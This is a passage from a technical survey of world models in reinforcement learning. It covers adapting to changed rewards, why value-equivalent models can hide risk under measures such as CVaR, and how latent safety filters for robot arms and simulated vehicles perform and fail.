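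The last test used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. The models had 24 states and four treatment combinations. The training rewards favored healthy blood pressure and kidney function, and the new rewards put more weight on oxygen levels and consciousness. The decision-focused model again did much worse on the new rewards, the maximum-likelihood model was steadier but poor throughout, and the robust model did best. No patients were treated using the models' plans, so these returns are estimates from reweighted records.

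In all three tests, robust training covered the range of rewards used later. The tests are fairly good evidence that training for several known objectives works better than training for one, but they don't show that the robust model could handle a hazard that appears in neither $R_1$ nor $R_2$.

### Adapting to a local change

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, tested whether agents can use what they have learned when a reward changes in one place. An agent can finish at either of two goals, the first worth 4 points and the second worth 2, so it learns to head for the first. The first goal's value then drops to 1. For a while the agent trains only in a small area around that goal, which it can't leave, and then it returns to the full environment. The transitions never change. With an accurate model and a good planner, it should head for the second goal immediately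 from almost everywhere.

The regret measures the extra training an agent needs. It is the sum of training steps, each weighted by the share of test runs that miss the better goal. In a small gridworld, van Seijen and colleagues compared models that predict different numbers of steps ahead.

| Model predicts | Regret with no earlier training | Regret after earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
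| 2 steps ahead | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

When a model takes the current action and predicts the state five steps later, its predictions depend on the agent following its old policy in between. Such a model helped the agent learn a single task, but the earlier training became useless once the best policy changed.

They then tested MuZero on Mountain Car with two goals. Its regret was between 2,240 and 6,120 steps, depending on its settings, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a standard method that learns no model. So MuZero reused some of its knowledge, but even its best result was far from the ideal of zero. Doubling the search simulations from 50 to 100 made little difference. They suggest that MuZero's dependence on its old policy is a possible cause, but they did not test this directly.

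Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that training for values can't fully explain why agents fail to adapt. They tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn to reconstruct camera images, on a simulated arm with two targets, and neither adapted when the first target's reward changed. Agents that kept their old data kept overestimating that reward, while agents that discarded it learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Wan and colleagues also suspect that MuZero struggles partly because it updates values only along the paths it has recently taken.

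A simpler method, with a linear model that doesn't depend on the policy, adapted almost perfectly in a version of Mountain Car, but a neural-network version of the same method didn't. These experiments test whole agents, including their memory and planning, so they are weak evidence about the transition model alone. An evaluator could avoid several of the problems by writing down the new reward and planning again from scratch, but only if the model's states contain the information the new reward depends on.

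### Making room for later questions

Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026), in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, propose building this in from the start. They point out that the learned states of MuZero and TD-MPC may depend entirely on the training rewards, and Dreamer's partly. Their model, which extends DreamerV3, predicts a few named properties $s$, such as the agent's location, from its latent state $z$. The reward may depend only on these:

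$$\hat P(r\mid z)=\sum_s P(r\mid s)\,\hat P(s\mid z).$$

An engineer can ask about a new goal or danger zone by replacing $P(r\mid s)$ and leaving the rest of the model alone. Tamassia and colleagues report that this method generalises better to new tasks than purely neural models do. It assumes that the dynamics stay the same and that the new question uses the same properties, so a model with a location property can handle a new danger zone but not a coolant leak.

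The properties also need labels. If training uses only the reward, the network may learn any mapping that is good enough for the original task, so the output called "location" may not represent location. If only some places have labels, the network may assign every state to one of those places. Tamassia and colleagues add a penalty for overconfidence to discourage this.

How the model represents uncertainty matters too. In one example, the model treats the two coordinates of a location as independent given the latent state. Suppose that, given the latent state, a robot is equally likely to be at (0, 0) or (1, 1). The model then assigns a 25% chance to (0, 1), where the robot never goes. If the danger zone is at (1, 1), the model estimates the risk at 25% when it is actually 50%.

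*Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023) trains a model before any task reward is available. A version of MuZero with a consistency loss first explores, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar observations, and is then trained further on tasks. In Crafter, a survival game, it scored 16.4 after 150 million steps of exploration and a million steps of task training. An agent given only the million steps of task training scored 4.4, and human experts score about 50. On a simulated robot desk, pre-training made learning faster but didn't improve the final success rate. In a third set of tasks, with unfamiliar objects, it helped slightly and only early on.

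In Crafter, keeping the dynamics network helped, and so did keeping the policy network. Walker and colleagues always continued training with the new reward, and expected that replacing parts of the agent without it would cause catastrophic losses. Their results show that a general model is a useful starting point for learning a new task, but an engineer who wants a failure estimate before the first failure can't rely on such training.

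*TD-JEPA* (2025) learns from transitions without rewards and can then choose a policy for any reward supplied later. On 13 datasets of simulated movement, navigation and object handling, it matched or beat the best existing methods. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) reports promising signs of transfer between tasks in the real world, including in an experiment that kept only the encoder and dynamics and relearned everything else. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews this area and finds that knowledge acquired without a task reward can reduce the learning needed later, and sometimes eliminate it. It finds no single agent that keeps acquiring such knowledge, retains it with limited memory, and applies it when a new reward appears unannounced. This work is mainly about earning reward, so it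 offers little evidence on how accurately these models predict the probability of a rare failure.

Training on general predictions also can't supply a fact missing from the data. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a model, written as program code, that matched the real system to within a billionth everywhere it was tested. Planning with it earned almost none of the available reward because it lacked one rule that the test data never covered. Reweighting the training loss can't recover such a rule, so the paper recommends changing the test data instead. For a new safety quantity, that means including situations where the new kind of failure can happen.

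## Can a model that gets averages right be trusted about risk?

Value functions are averages, and two controllers with the same average can carry very different risks. Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road that always earns 5 points, or a shortcut that earns 10 points on 90% of trips and loses 40 on the rest. Both average 5. A model in which the shortcut always earns 5 is properly value equivalent because it gives every choice of route its true value, but you couldn't use it to learn that the shortcut loses 40 points on one trip in ten.

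A risk measure turns the whole distribution of the return $G$, the total discounted reward of a run, into a single number. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, asked which risk measures a value-equivalent model can serve. The variance-penalised return is $\mathbb E[G]-\lambda\operatorname{Var}(G)$, where $\lambda$ sets the price of variability. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\tau$ is the average of the worst share $\tau$ of outcomes. Both the mean and CVaR are examples of a spectral risk measure,

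$$\rho_\varphi(G)=\int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\varphi(u)\,du,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the outcome at position $u$ when we line up all outcomes from worst to best. The weights $\varphi(u)$ are non-negative, average 1 and never increase as outcomes improve. Equal weights give the mean, and a weight of $1/\tau$ on the worst share $\tau$, with nothing on the rest, gives CVaR.

| Risk measure | Main road | Shortcut, truth | Shortcut, model |
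|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean minus 0.01 × variance | 5 | 2.75 | 5 |
| CVaR at 10% | 5 | −40 | 5 |
| CVaR at 20% | 5 | −15 | 5 |
| Spectral: weight 3 on the worst fifth, 0.5 on the rest | 5 | −5 | 5 |

### What a value-equivalent model can hide

Kastner and colleagues give an example with one state, two actions and a discount of 1/2. Action a always gives a reward of 0, and action b gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the agent always chooses b, the first reward determines whether the return is above or below 0, the second determines which half of that range it falls in, and so on, so the return is uniform between −2 and 2. In the model, b always gives 0. Every policy has a value of 0 in both the model and the true environment, so the model is properly value equivalent. But the CVaR of always choosing b is 0 in the model and $2\tau-2$ in the true environment, or −1.8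 at the 10% level.

Breaking ties cautiously would not reliably prevent this mistake. The model makes the two actions look equally good, but if b's reward were 0.01 higher per step, both in reality and in the model, the planner would strictly prefer b. Its predicted CVaR would be 0.02, when the true figure is −1.78.

The model in this example has the wrong rewards, but wrong transitions can cause the same problem. With $\gamma=0.99$, suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever or to one that gives −1 at every step forever. The action's CVaR at 10% is −99. A model in which the action leads to a state that gives zero reward forever has the right value everywhere, but a CVaR of 0. A deterministic latent model makes this kind of substitution whenever it replaces several possible next states with one state of average value.

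Proposition 3.1 shows that the problem affects every risk measure that depends on more than the mean. Under such a measure, two actions can have reward distributions with the same mean but different risk. A model that always gives the mean reward for each action is value equivalent, but in it the riskier action is as good as the safer one. So planning in value-equivalent models can be optimal in every environment only if the risk measure is an increasing function of the mean. A particular model may still do well in a particular environment.

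Proposition 3.2 gives a lower bound on the possible loss. In its simplest form, from Kastner and colleagues' first version of the paper, it covers spectral measures that give no weight to the best share $\varepsilon$ of outcomes. For some environment and some value-equivalent model, planning in the model loses at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

from every state. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=1/2$, the bound is 0.2 for CVaR at 90%, 1 at 50% and 1.8 at 10%, on a scale from −2 to 2. The one-state example attains it exactly.

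The proof relies on the uniform returns produced by a discount of 1/2, so it doesn't establish the formula for other discounts. At $\gamma=0.99$ the formula gives 90 for CVaR at 10%, but the same example loses only about 12, because many small gambles mostly cancel out. The single bet on a permanent state loses 99 compared with doing nothing, but only from the state where the agent places the bet.

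### Matching more than the mean

The most thorough remedy is distribution equivalence, which requires the model to give the true distribution of returns for every policy. Every policy then has the same risk in the model as in reality under any risk measure, so the best policy in the model is also the best in reality.

An exact return distribution can take infinitely many numbers to describe, so a program has to store an approximation, such as 51 quantiles. A single Bellman update usually produces a distribution that the approximation can't represent. The theorem also covers only policies that depend on the current state alone. For many risk measures, the best policy also depends on how much the agent has already lost, and there may be no best policy among those that use only the current state. Kastner and colleagues prove a weaker result for that case. If one policy is at least as good as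 another from every state in the model, the same holds in reality.

Their practical version, statistical functional equivalence, matches only a chosen list of statistics $\psi_1,\ldots,\psi_m$ of the return, again for every policy. Proposition 5.10 says that planning in such a model is optimal for any risk measure of the form

$$\rho=\alpha_0+\alpha_1\psi_1+\cdots+\alpha_m\psi_m.$$

A model that matches a set of statistics also gives the correct value for any function of them. Matching the mean and the mean square of the return is therefore enough to get the variance-penalised return right, even though the variance contains the square of the mean.

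The mean square $M$ also has its own Bellman equation:

$$M(s)=\mathbb E\big[r^2+2\gamma r\,V(s')+\gamma^2M(s')\big].$$

If the rewards are known and depend only on the current state and action, a model that already matches the values has to match only one more function, the expected $M$ at the next state. The wrong model of the permanent bet fails this requirement, because $M$ is 10,000 in both states the bet can really lead to and 0 in the state the model predicts.

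CVaR needs more than these two statistics. A gain or loss of 1 with equal probability has mean 0, variance 1 and a CVaR at 10% of −1. A 10% chance of losing 3, with a gain of 1/3 otherwise, has the same mean and variance but a CVaR of −3. In general, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ guarantee only that

$$\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}}\;\le\;\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\;\le\;\mu.$$

With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the lower limit is −3 at the 10% level, about −10 at 1% and about −32 at 0.1%. So the guarantee is weakest for the rare outcomes that usually matter most for safety.

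### How well it works

Kastner and colleagues tested the two-moment version in three small environments. In one, an agent crosses four connected rooms and slips on 20% of its moves. Some squares give a small reward if a move succeeds and a large penalty if the agent slips. The average reward on these squares is slightly positive, so a planner that considers only averages will walk through them. The other two tasks were a windy cliff walk and a frozen lake with holes. For each task, the team fitted models to 1,000 random policies, planned for CVaR in each model, and ran the resulting policies in the real environment. Over 20 repetitions, the two-moment models led to a better CVaR at 50% than the value-equivalent models in all three tasks. The theory doesn't guarantee this improvement, because two moments don't determine CVaR.

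The larger test was option trading, where an agent sees a stock's price and the time left, and decides when to exercise an option. The agent trained on simulated prices and was tested on real prices of ten Dow stocks from 2016 to 2019. Kastner and colleagues gave an existing model-free, risk-sensitive learner a model fitted to its own return statistics. After 10,000 interactions, the new model significantly improved CVaR at all levels below about 80%, while a value-equivalent model did badly at the low levels. The new model's advantage over a maximum-likelihood model grew when the state contained six irrelevant numbers instead of two.

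However, like the uncorrected MuZero-style loss, the training loss in this test favours models that are too certain, because it compares the return statistics of the real next state with those of a next state drawn from the model. Training can therefore remove the spread that a risk estimate needs.

A model fitted to learned return statistics will also copy their errors. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026), a single-author preprint, checked the return distributions that three standard algorithms learned on three simplified Atari games. Prasad looked for states where these distributions implied the strongest risk trade-off between the agent's two best actions, then restarted the game from those states 2,000 times for each action. Depending on the game and the algorithm, 40–95% of the trade-offs were false, and almost none could be confirmed. In a test environment with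 real gambles built in, the same check confirmed the trade-off in 97% of states.

Choosing actions by the learned CVaR estimates sometimes helped and sometimes did harm. For one algorithm, this led to the safer action 81% of the time in Breakout, compared with 44% for choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, the figures were 34% and 63%. Training the agent for CVaR didn't fix the false trade-offs. These tests examined value estimates, not transition models. They mostly found false alarms, so they provide less evidence of how often such estimates miss a real danger.

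An accurate distribution helps only if the planner uses it. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) points out that the same trained model can lead to different decisions depending on whether the planner uses its average prediction or the full distribution. The average may lie between two possible futures and match neither. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) therefore builds a tree search for risk-sensitive planning around distributions, and compares planners by the CVaR of the policies they recommend. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) argues that a model's uncertainty about its own predictions fails as a risk signal, so it may not be a substitute for the distribution.

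### Why failure probabilities are an exception, and where the exception ends

A failure probability is itself an average, so a value-equivalent model can get it exactly right. Each run either fails or doesn't, so the failure probability $p$ determines the distribution of this outcome and every risk measure of it. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives the CVaR at level $\alpha$ as $1-p/\alpha$ for $p\le\alpha$, when a failure scores 0 and any other run scores 1. Errors in $p$ are multiplied by $1/\alpha$, so at the 1% level an error of 0.001 in $p$ changes the CVaR by 0.1.

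But $p$ doesn't determine how bad the failures are, when they happen or whether they happen together. In each row of this table, the model gets both the failure probability and the average in the last column right.

| | Truth | Model | Average they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.9% of runs cost 1, 0.1% cost 1,000 | 1% of runs cost 100.9 | Cost of 1.009 per run |
| Timing | Failure at step 1 or step 99, equally often | Failure always at step 50 | 50 steps to failure |
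| Clustering | All 100 machines fail together on 1% of days | Each machine fails independently on 1% of days | 1 failure per day |

In the severity example, the model gives the right average cost for the worst 1% of runs, 100.9. But for the worst 0.1%, the true average is 1,000 and the model still gives 100.9. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) uses CVaR because it distinguishes between outcomes in the tail, but CVaR does this only if we choose a level further into the tail than the point where failures begin.

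When a failure happens matters if somebody can intervene. An operator who needs ten steps to stop the machine could prevent every failure in the model, but only half of them in reality. A discounted failure score doesn't show how many failures the operator could prevent, because it combines how likely a failure is with how soon it comes.

Clustering of failures may be the easiest to miss, because the model is right about each of the 100 machines individually. On the worst 1% of days, all 100 machines fail, but the model predicts an average of 4.4 failures. The chance of ten or more failures in a day is 1%, but the model's estimate is below one in ten million. An emergency service that relied on this model would have far too few crews.

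An engineer can turn these questions back into averages. "The cost exceeds 500", "the machine fails within ten steps" and "ten machines fail on the same day" are all events with a probability, and each has its own value function once the state records the cost, the time or the number of failures so far. The same is true of CVaR, because

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(G)=\max_c\Big\{c-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[\max(c-G,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

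and for each threshold $c$ the expectation is an ordinary average. But these are new functions, so accuracy on the original failure probability doesn't carry over to them automatically.

Maximum likelihood doesn't require choosing the questions in advance, and *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2024) uses it to fit transition models for risk-sensitive learning. Suppose rewards are known, returns lie in a range of width $B$, and the total variation distance between the learned and true transitions is at most $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. Then the error in CVaR, the average of the worst fraction $\tau$ of returns, is at most $BH\epsilon/\tau$. If the total cost over 100 steps is between 0 and 1,000, this bound guarantees the average of the worst 1% to within 10 only when $\epsilon$ is at most one in a million.

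Another option is to learn the distribution of possible futures under one policy without fixing a reward. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze in which a policy turns back, goes right or goes left with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The standard successor measure records the average share of discounted time spent in each place, which blends the three routes together. The distributional version keeps the routes separate, along with their probabilities. Given a reward that depends only on the state, it provides the whole distribution of returns, and therefore any risk measure, without further training. It describes only one policy, so a new controller requires training a new model.

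## What happens when safety is checked inside a latent model?

Robotics researchers already use latent models for safety checks. A latent safety filter takes each action that a person or program proposes for a robot, uses the latent model to predict its consequences, and overrides the action if the prediction looks dangerous. Most of these models learn to reconstruct camera images or to predict an encoding of the next image, not to predict values, so the theorems about value equivalence don't apply to them directly. But the same worry applies, because the filters only work if the latent state keeps the information that the safety property depends on.

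### From robot data to an override

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built the first of these filters. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, works out from which states a failure can no longer be avoided. Their version has four steps:

1. Record the robot's camera images and actions, and train an encoder and a transition model on them.
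2. Label the images as safe or failed, and train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on the latent states. It should be positive in safe states and negative in failed ones.
3. Compute a safety value for each latent state, the worst margin that the best actions can keep:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\,\mathbb E_{z'\sim\hat P}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

4. For each proposed action, predict the next latent state. If its safety value is above a threshold, let the action through. Otherwise, take the action with the highest safety value.

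The classifier can define failures that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling a bag of sweets. The safety value also accounts for future states. If the margin is 0.8 now but even the best action leads to a state with value −0.2, the current value is −0.2, which means failure is unavoidable even though it hasn't happened yet. In one simulated run, a robot arm knocked over two blocks. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but the safety value had turned negative at step 14, as they began to tip.

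This number is a margin on the classifier's own scale, not a failure probability, and in a random model it is an average over the possible next states. A 90% chance of reaching a value of 0.5 and a 10% chance of −0.5 average to 0.4, which would pass a threshold of 0.3. Nakamura and colleagues mention that CVaR or the worst of several samples could replace the average.

Latent states can contain hundreds of numbers, so in practice reinforcement learning approximates the safety value from short runs inside the model. The update also needs a discount to converge:

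$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\,\mathbb E_{z'\sim\hat P}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}.$$

Like a discounted failure score, this gives distant failures less weight. Suppose the margin stays at 0.8 until an unavoidable failure $n$ steps later, and then stays at −0.2. The discounted value is $0.8-\gamma^n$, which with $\gamma=0.99$ is still positive 30 steps before the failure. A threshold of 0.3 would detect the failure up to 68 steps ahead.

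### What the first filters achieved

The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The latent model learned from images and the car's heading over 2,000 runs of random driving. Checked against the exact solution, the filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 states where a collision was still avoidable, its safety policy avoided the collision 240 times, compared with 246 for a version given the car's true position.

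In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The unfiltered policy toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs, and the filter reduced this to 20%. A competing filter, based on a safety critic's estimate of discounted failure probability, reached 22% only with a threshold so strict that 70% of runs never finished.

Nakamura and colleagues then tested a real robot arm picking up an open bag of Skittles. The model's data included 150 runs with spills, because a filter can only avoid outcomes that its model can predict. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. The filter also worked with bags of other colours, but failed with two kinds of M&M's bag. M&M's bags are stiffer, so a likely explanation is that the encoder recognised a bag of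 sweets but the transition model predicted the wrong motion.

The method comes with no formal guarantee, because errors in the model, the classifier and the approximate safety value can add up.

### When the camera can't see the danger

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when the safety-relevant variable is missing from the observations. A robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials with an ordinary colour camera, but succeeded in every trial when an infrared camera was added.

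A simulated version shows how such a filter can go wrong. A vehicle heats up on a hot area of floor but looks burnt in ordinary images only after it leaves. The filter trained on these images kept the vehicle on the hot area, where it overheated. The classifier had learned to detect visible damage, so staying there was the safest policy in the model.

To detect such a gap before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation $X$ reveals about the safety label $Y$. The mutual information is

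$$I(Y;X)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y\mid X)$ the uncertainty that remains after seeing $X$. They train a simple classifier on the encoded observation and use its prediction loss in place of $H(Y\mid X)$, which gives a lower bound. For the wax, the colour image removed at least 22% of the uncertainty and the infrared image at least 80%. Ordinary accuracy made the colour camera look much better, at 87%, because most states were safe. Since the estimate is only a lower bound, a low score may also mean that the simple classifier missed something.

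Their remedy uses the infrared camera only during training. The model receives colour images but has to reconstruct the infrared images too.

| | Colour only | Colour and infrared | Colour, trained to reconstruct infrared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label uncertainty removed by the input | 22% | 85% | 15% |
| F1 score of safety predictions over 16 steps (1 is perfect) | 0.899 | 0.986 | 0.943 |
| Trials in which the robot lifted the pan | 15% | 100% | 100% |
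| Infrared brightness at intervention (overheated above 0.75) | 0.59 ± 0.30 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |

After the extra training, the filter lifted the pan every time, but usually earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures, because a colour image still doesn't show how hot the wax is. The colour-only model seems to have failed because it mispredicted the effect of lifting the pan. In one run it predicted that lifting would lead to overheating, which gave its safety policy little basis for doing so.

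In other cases the camera shows a failure only once it has happened. Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill had happened. But when the robot tilted a full bottle 50 times, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model with a touch sensor did so only once.

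For this problem they kept the model and adjusted the filter's threshold by conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from held-out examples. They set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the predicted probabilities for 50 movements that had caused spills. If a new spill-causing movement is exchangeable with those 50, meaning that all orderings of the 51 are equally likely, its predicted probability has at most a 6/51 chance, or about 12%, of falling below the threshold. This limits the share of spill-causing movements the filter accepts, however poor the model is.

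When the model is poor, the filter keeps this guarantee but refuses more safe movements. The threshold was 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the one with touch. Both filters let through 14% of pours from a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the colour-only filter allowed 18%.

### When the encoder drops what the camera shows

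Better sensors don't help if the encoder discards their information. If it maps a safe state and a dangerous state to the same latent state, no filter that uses only the latent state can tell them apart. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how often this happens.

Earlier theoretical work handles the problem with safety margins. One margin covers the error of the latent dynamics. Another, the fibre defect, covers differences in safety between real states that share a latent state. If the same latent state can represent a robot 50 centimetres or 5 centimetres from an edge, a certificate calculated for 50 centimetres needs a margin of 45 centimetres. Calculating the fibre defect requires the true states, which engineers often don't have.

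Mootz and colleagues use recorded transitions, each labelled safe or hazardous by whether the robot could still brake safely after the action. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and measure the overlap, which is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject at least this share of safe transitions to reject every recorded hazard. For example, if one cell has 70 safe transitions and another has 30 safe ones and a hazard, the overlap is 30%, because the filter can only reject the hazard by rejecting the 30 safe transitions too.

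The experiment used a ball moving through a simulated maze with a block in a random place. The block appears in the images but not in the measurements of the ball's position and speed. The data came from 3,000 runs of random actions, and 16.8% of transitions were hazards. The experiment compared three filter designs: a classifier on a frozen model, a model with the safety labels added to its training loss, and a separate encoder trained only for safety. Each filter's threshold was set to accept about 2% of hazards.

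| | Classifier on frozen model | Labels in the model's loss | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Pairs of scenes told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The scenes in each of the 600 pairs differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the frozen model failed to distinguish the scenes in any pair. The block was visible in the encoder's input images, but the encoder didn't preserve that information, and adding the safety labels to the loss barely helped. With the separate encoder, the robot reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision.

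The table also shows that a filter can meet its safety target on average but fall far short of it for one type of hazard. The frozen-model filter met its 2% target over all hazards, yet accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. Most hazards came from the walls, which the filter could avoid using the ball's position and speed.

If the robot starts in a state where braking still works, the filter formally guarantees at most a 2% chance per step of moving to a state where it doesn't. This assumes that braking keeps the robot within the set of states where braking works, that the encoder and classifier were fixed before calibration, and that new hazards are exchangeable with the calibration hazards. Even under these assumptions, the risk accumulates over a run. If 16.8% of proposed actions are hazards, the filter accepts 2% of those hazards, and actions are independent, about 18% of 60-action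 runs would include an accepted hazard. The calibration hazards also came from random actions, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover actions chosen by a planner.

These results don't yet show that every robot needs a separate safety encoder, because the experiment used one environment and a single training run for each of the other two designs. The safety encoder also had a different architecture and an extra training target, the time needed to brake. Overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to 84–86% for the frozen model and 37% for the safety encoder. A trained classifier can separate transitions within a cell, which is why the first filter refused only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of 96%. The large difference on the scene pairs is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on how the cells are drawn.

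### When the imagined future is wrong

Even when a latent state contains the right information, the model can predict the wrong future from it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car drives towards a danger zone missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive on.

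Their filter, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as another kind of failure. If $u$ is the disagreement and $\epsilon$ the threshold, the new margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\big\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\},$$

where $\kappa>0$ sets the scale. The reachability calculation then looks for actions that avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block out of a stack, the failure rate was 41% with no filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%.

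UNISafe's conformal guarantee covers only false alarms. For a new run from the same source as the training data, it limits the probability that more than a chosen share of familiar transitions will be classified as unfamiliar. It doesn't ensure that the filter will detect an unfamiliar danger, because the calibration data contain none.

Several networks can also agree on the same wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement stayed low, and UNISafe let the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal instead measure the model's error directly, as the distance between the latent state it predicted and the encoding of what the camera then showed. Their filter uses the lowest safety value within a radius $q$ of the next prediction:

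$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q}V(z).$$

During the run, the radius generally grows after unexpectedly large errors, up to a fixed limit, and shrinks when predictions are accurate. In the slippery zone, it grew quickly enough for the filter to steer the car away.

A test on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato into a bin compared four filters in 480 replayed runs. When the model received delayed images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter. In simulation with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. The new filter finished more runs than UNISafe and failed much less often than the other two filters.

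Cao and Bansal's guarantee is about the radius, not about accidents. Over a run of $T$ steps, with probability at least $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of steps on which the model's error exceeds the radius is at most

$$\alpha+\alpha_{\text{traj}}+\frac{\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target share, $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ an allowance for the limit on the radius, and $\lambda$ the speed of adaptation. With the settings for the simulated arm, the bound is $0.3+17/T$, or 47% of steps in a 100-step run, and holds with probability 95%. Those steps could be the ones just before an accident. The bound also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may fail once the filter takes actions that the calibration runs never included. Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety.

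Neither method can reliably detect that the latent state is missing a variable. If the encoder keeps no information about the wax's temperature, the predicted and encoded states can agree perfectly while the wax overheats. UNISafe could also miss the problem, because its disagreement measure is designed to exclude uncertainty that the networks model as randomness, including uncertainty caused by a hidden variable.

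### New constraints at run time

All these filters learn a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a new one with an image, such as one showing objects in a part of the table that should stay clear. The filter compares the current latent state with the encoded image and counts the state as a failure if the two are too similar. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so the filter learns a safety value for many constraints.

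In the simulated car task, the safety policy avoided the forbidden area from 92.4% of safe starting states, about as often as a filter trained for a single area (90.8%). Reaching that rate required a projector, an extra network trained on known positions so that images of nearby places would count as similar. Without it, using the model's raw latent states, the rate was 83.6%.

Agrawal and colleagues also gave the safety value and policy only the projector's output, and the rate fell to 50.4%. The projector had kept the car's position but dropped its heading. Position alone can show that the car has entered a forbidden area, but not whether it will. The safety encoder of Mootz and colleagues was better suited to this kind of prediction, because its labels recorded what happened after each action and it received the ball's speed directly.

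The conformal guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the safety value, which reinforcement learning only approximates. If a new pair of images is exchangeable with the calibration pairs and shows what the user would call the same failure, the filter recognises it with at least the chosen probability. The guarantee also requires constraint pictures like those seen in training. In both the car and the table-sweeping tests, every constraint was a place to avoid, and the projector learned from position labels, so the results don't show that a robot given a picture of a broken vase would avoid breaking one.

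## Which models can be trusted for a whole class of properties?

An engineer who can't list every safety question in advance needs a model that is right about a whole class of them. Bisimulation defines such a class by grouping states. Each state has labels, which are yes-or-no facts somebody chose to record about it, such as "failed". Two states may share a group only if they have the same labels and, for every action, the same probability of moving to each group.

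Suppose a machine can be degraded in two ways, by a worn pump or by a worn valve. Every state has one of three labels: nominal, degraded or failed. Under the current policy, the worn states have these transition probabilities:

| From | Nominal | Worn pump | Worn valve | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pump | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Worn valve | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

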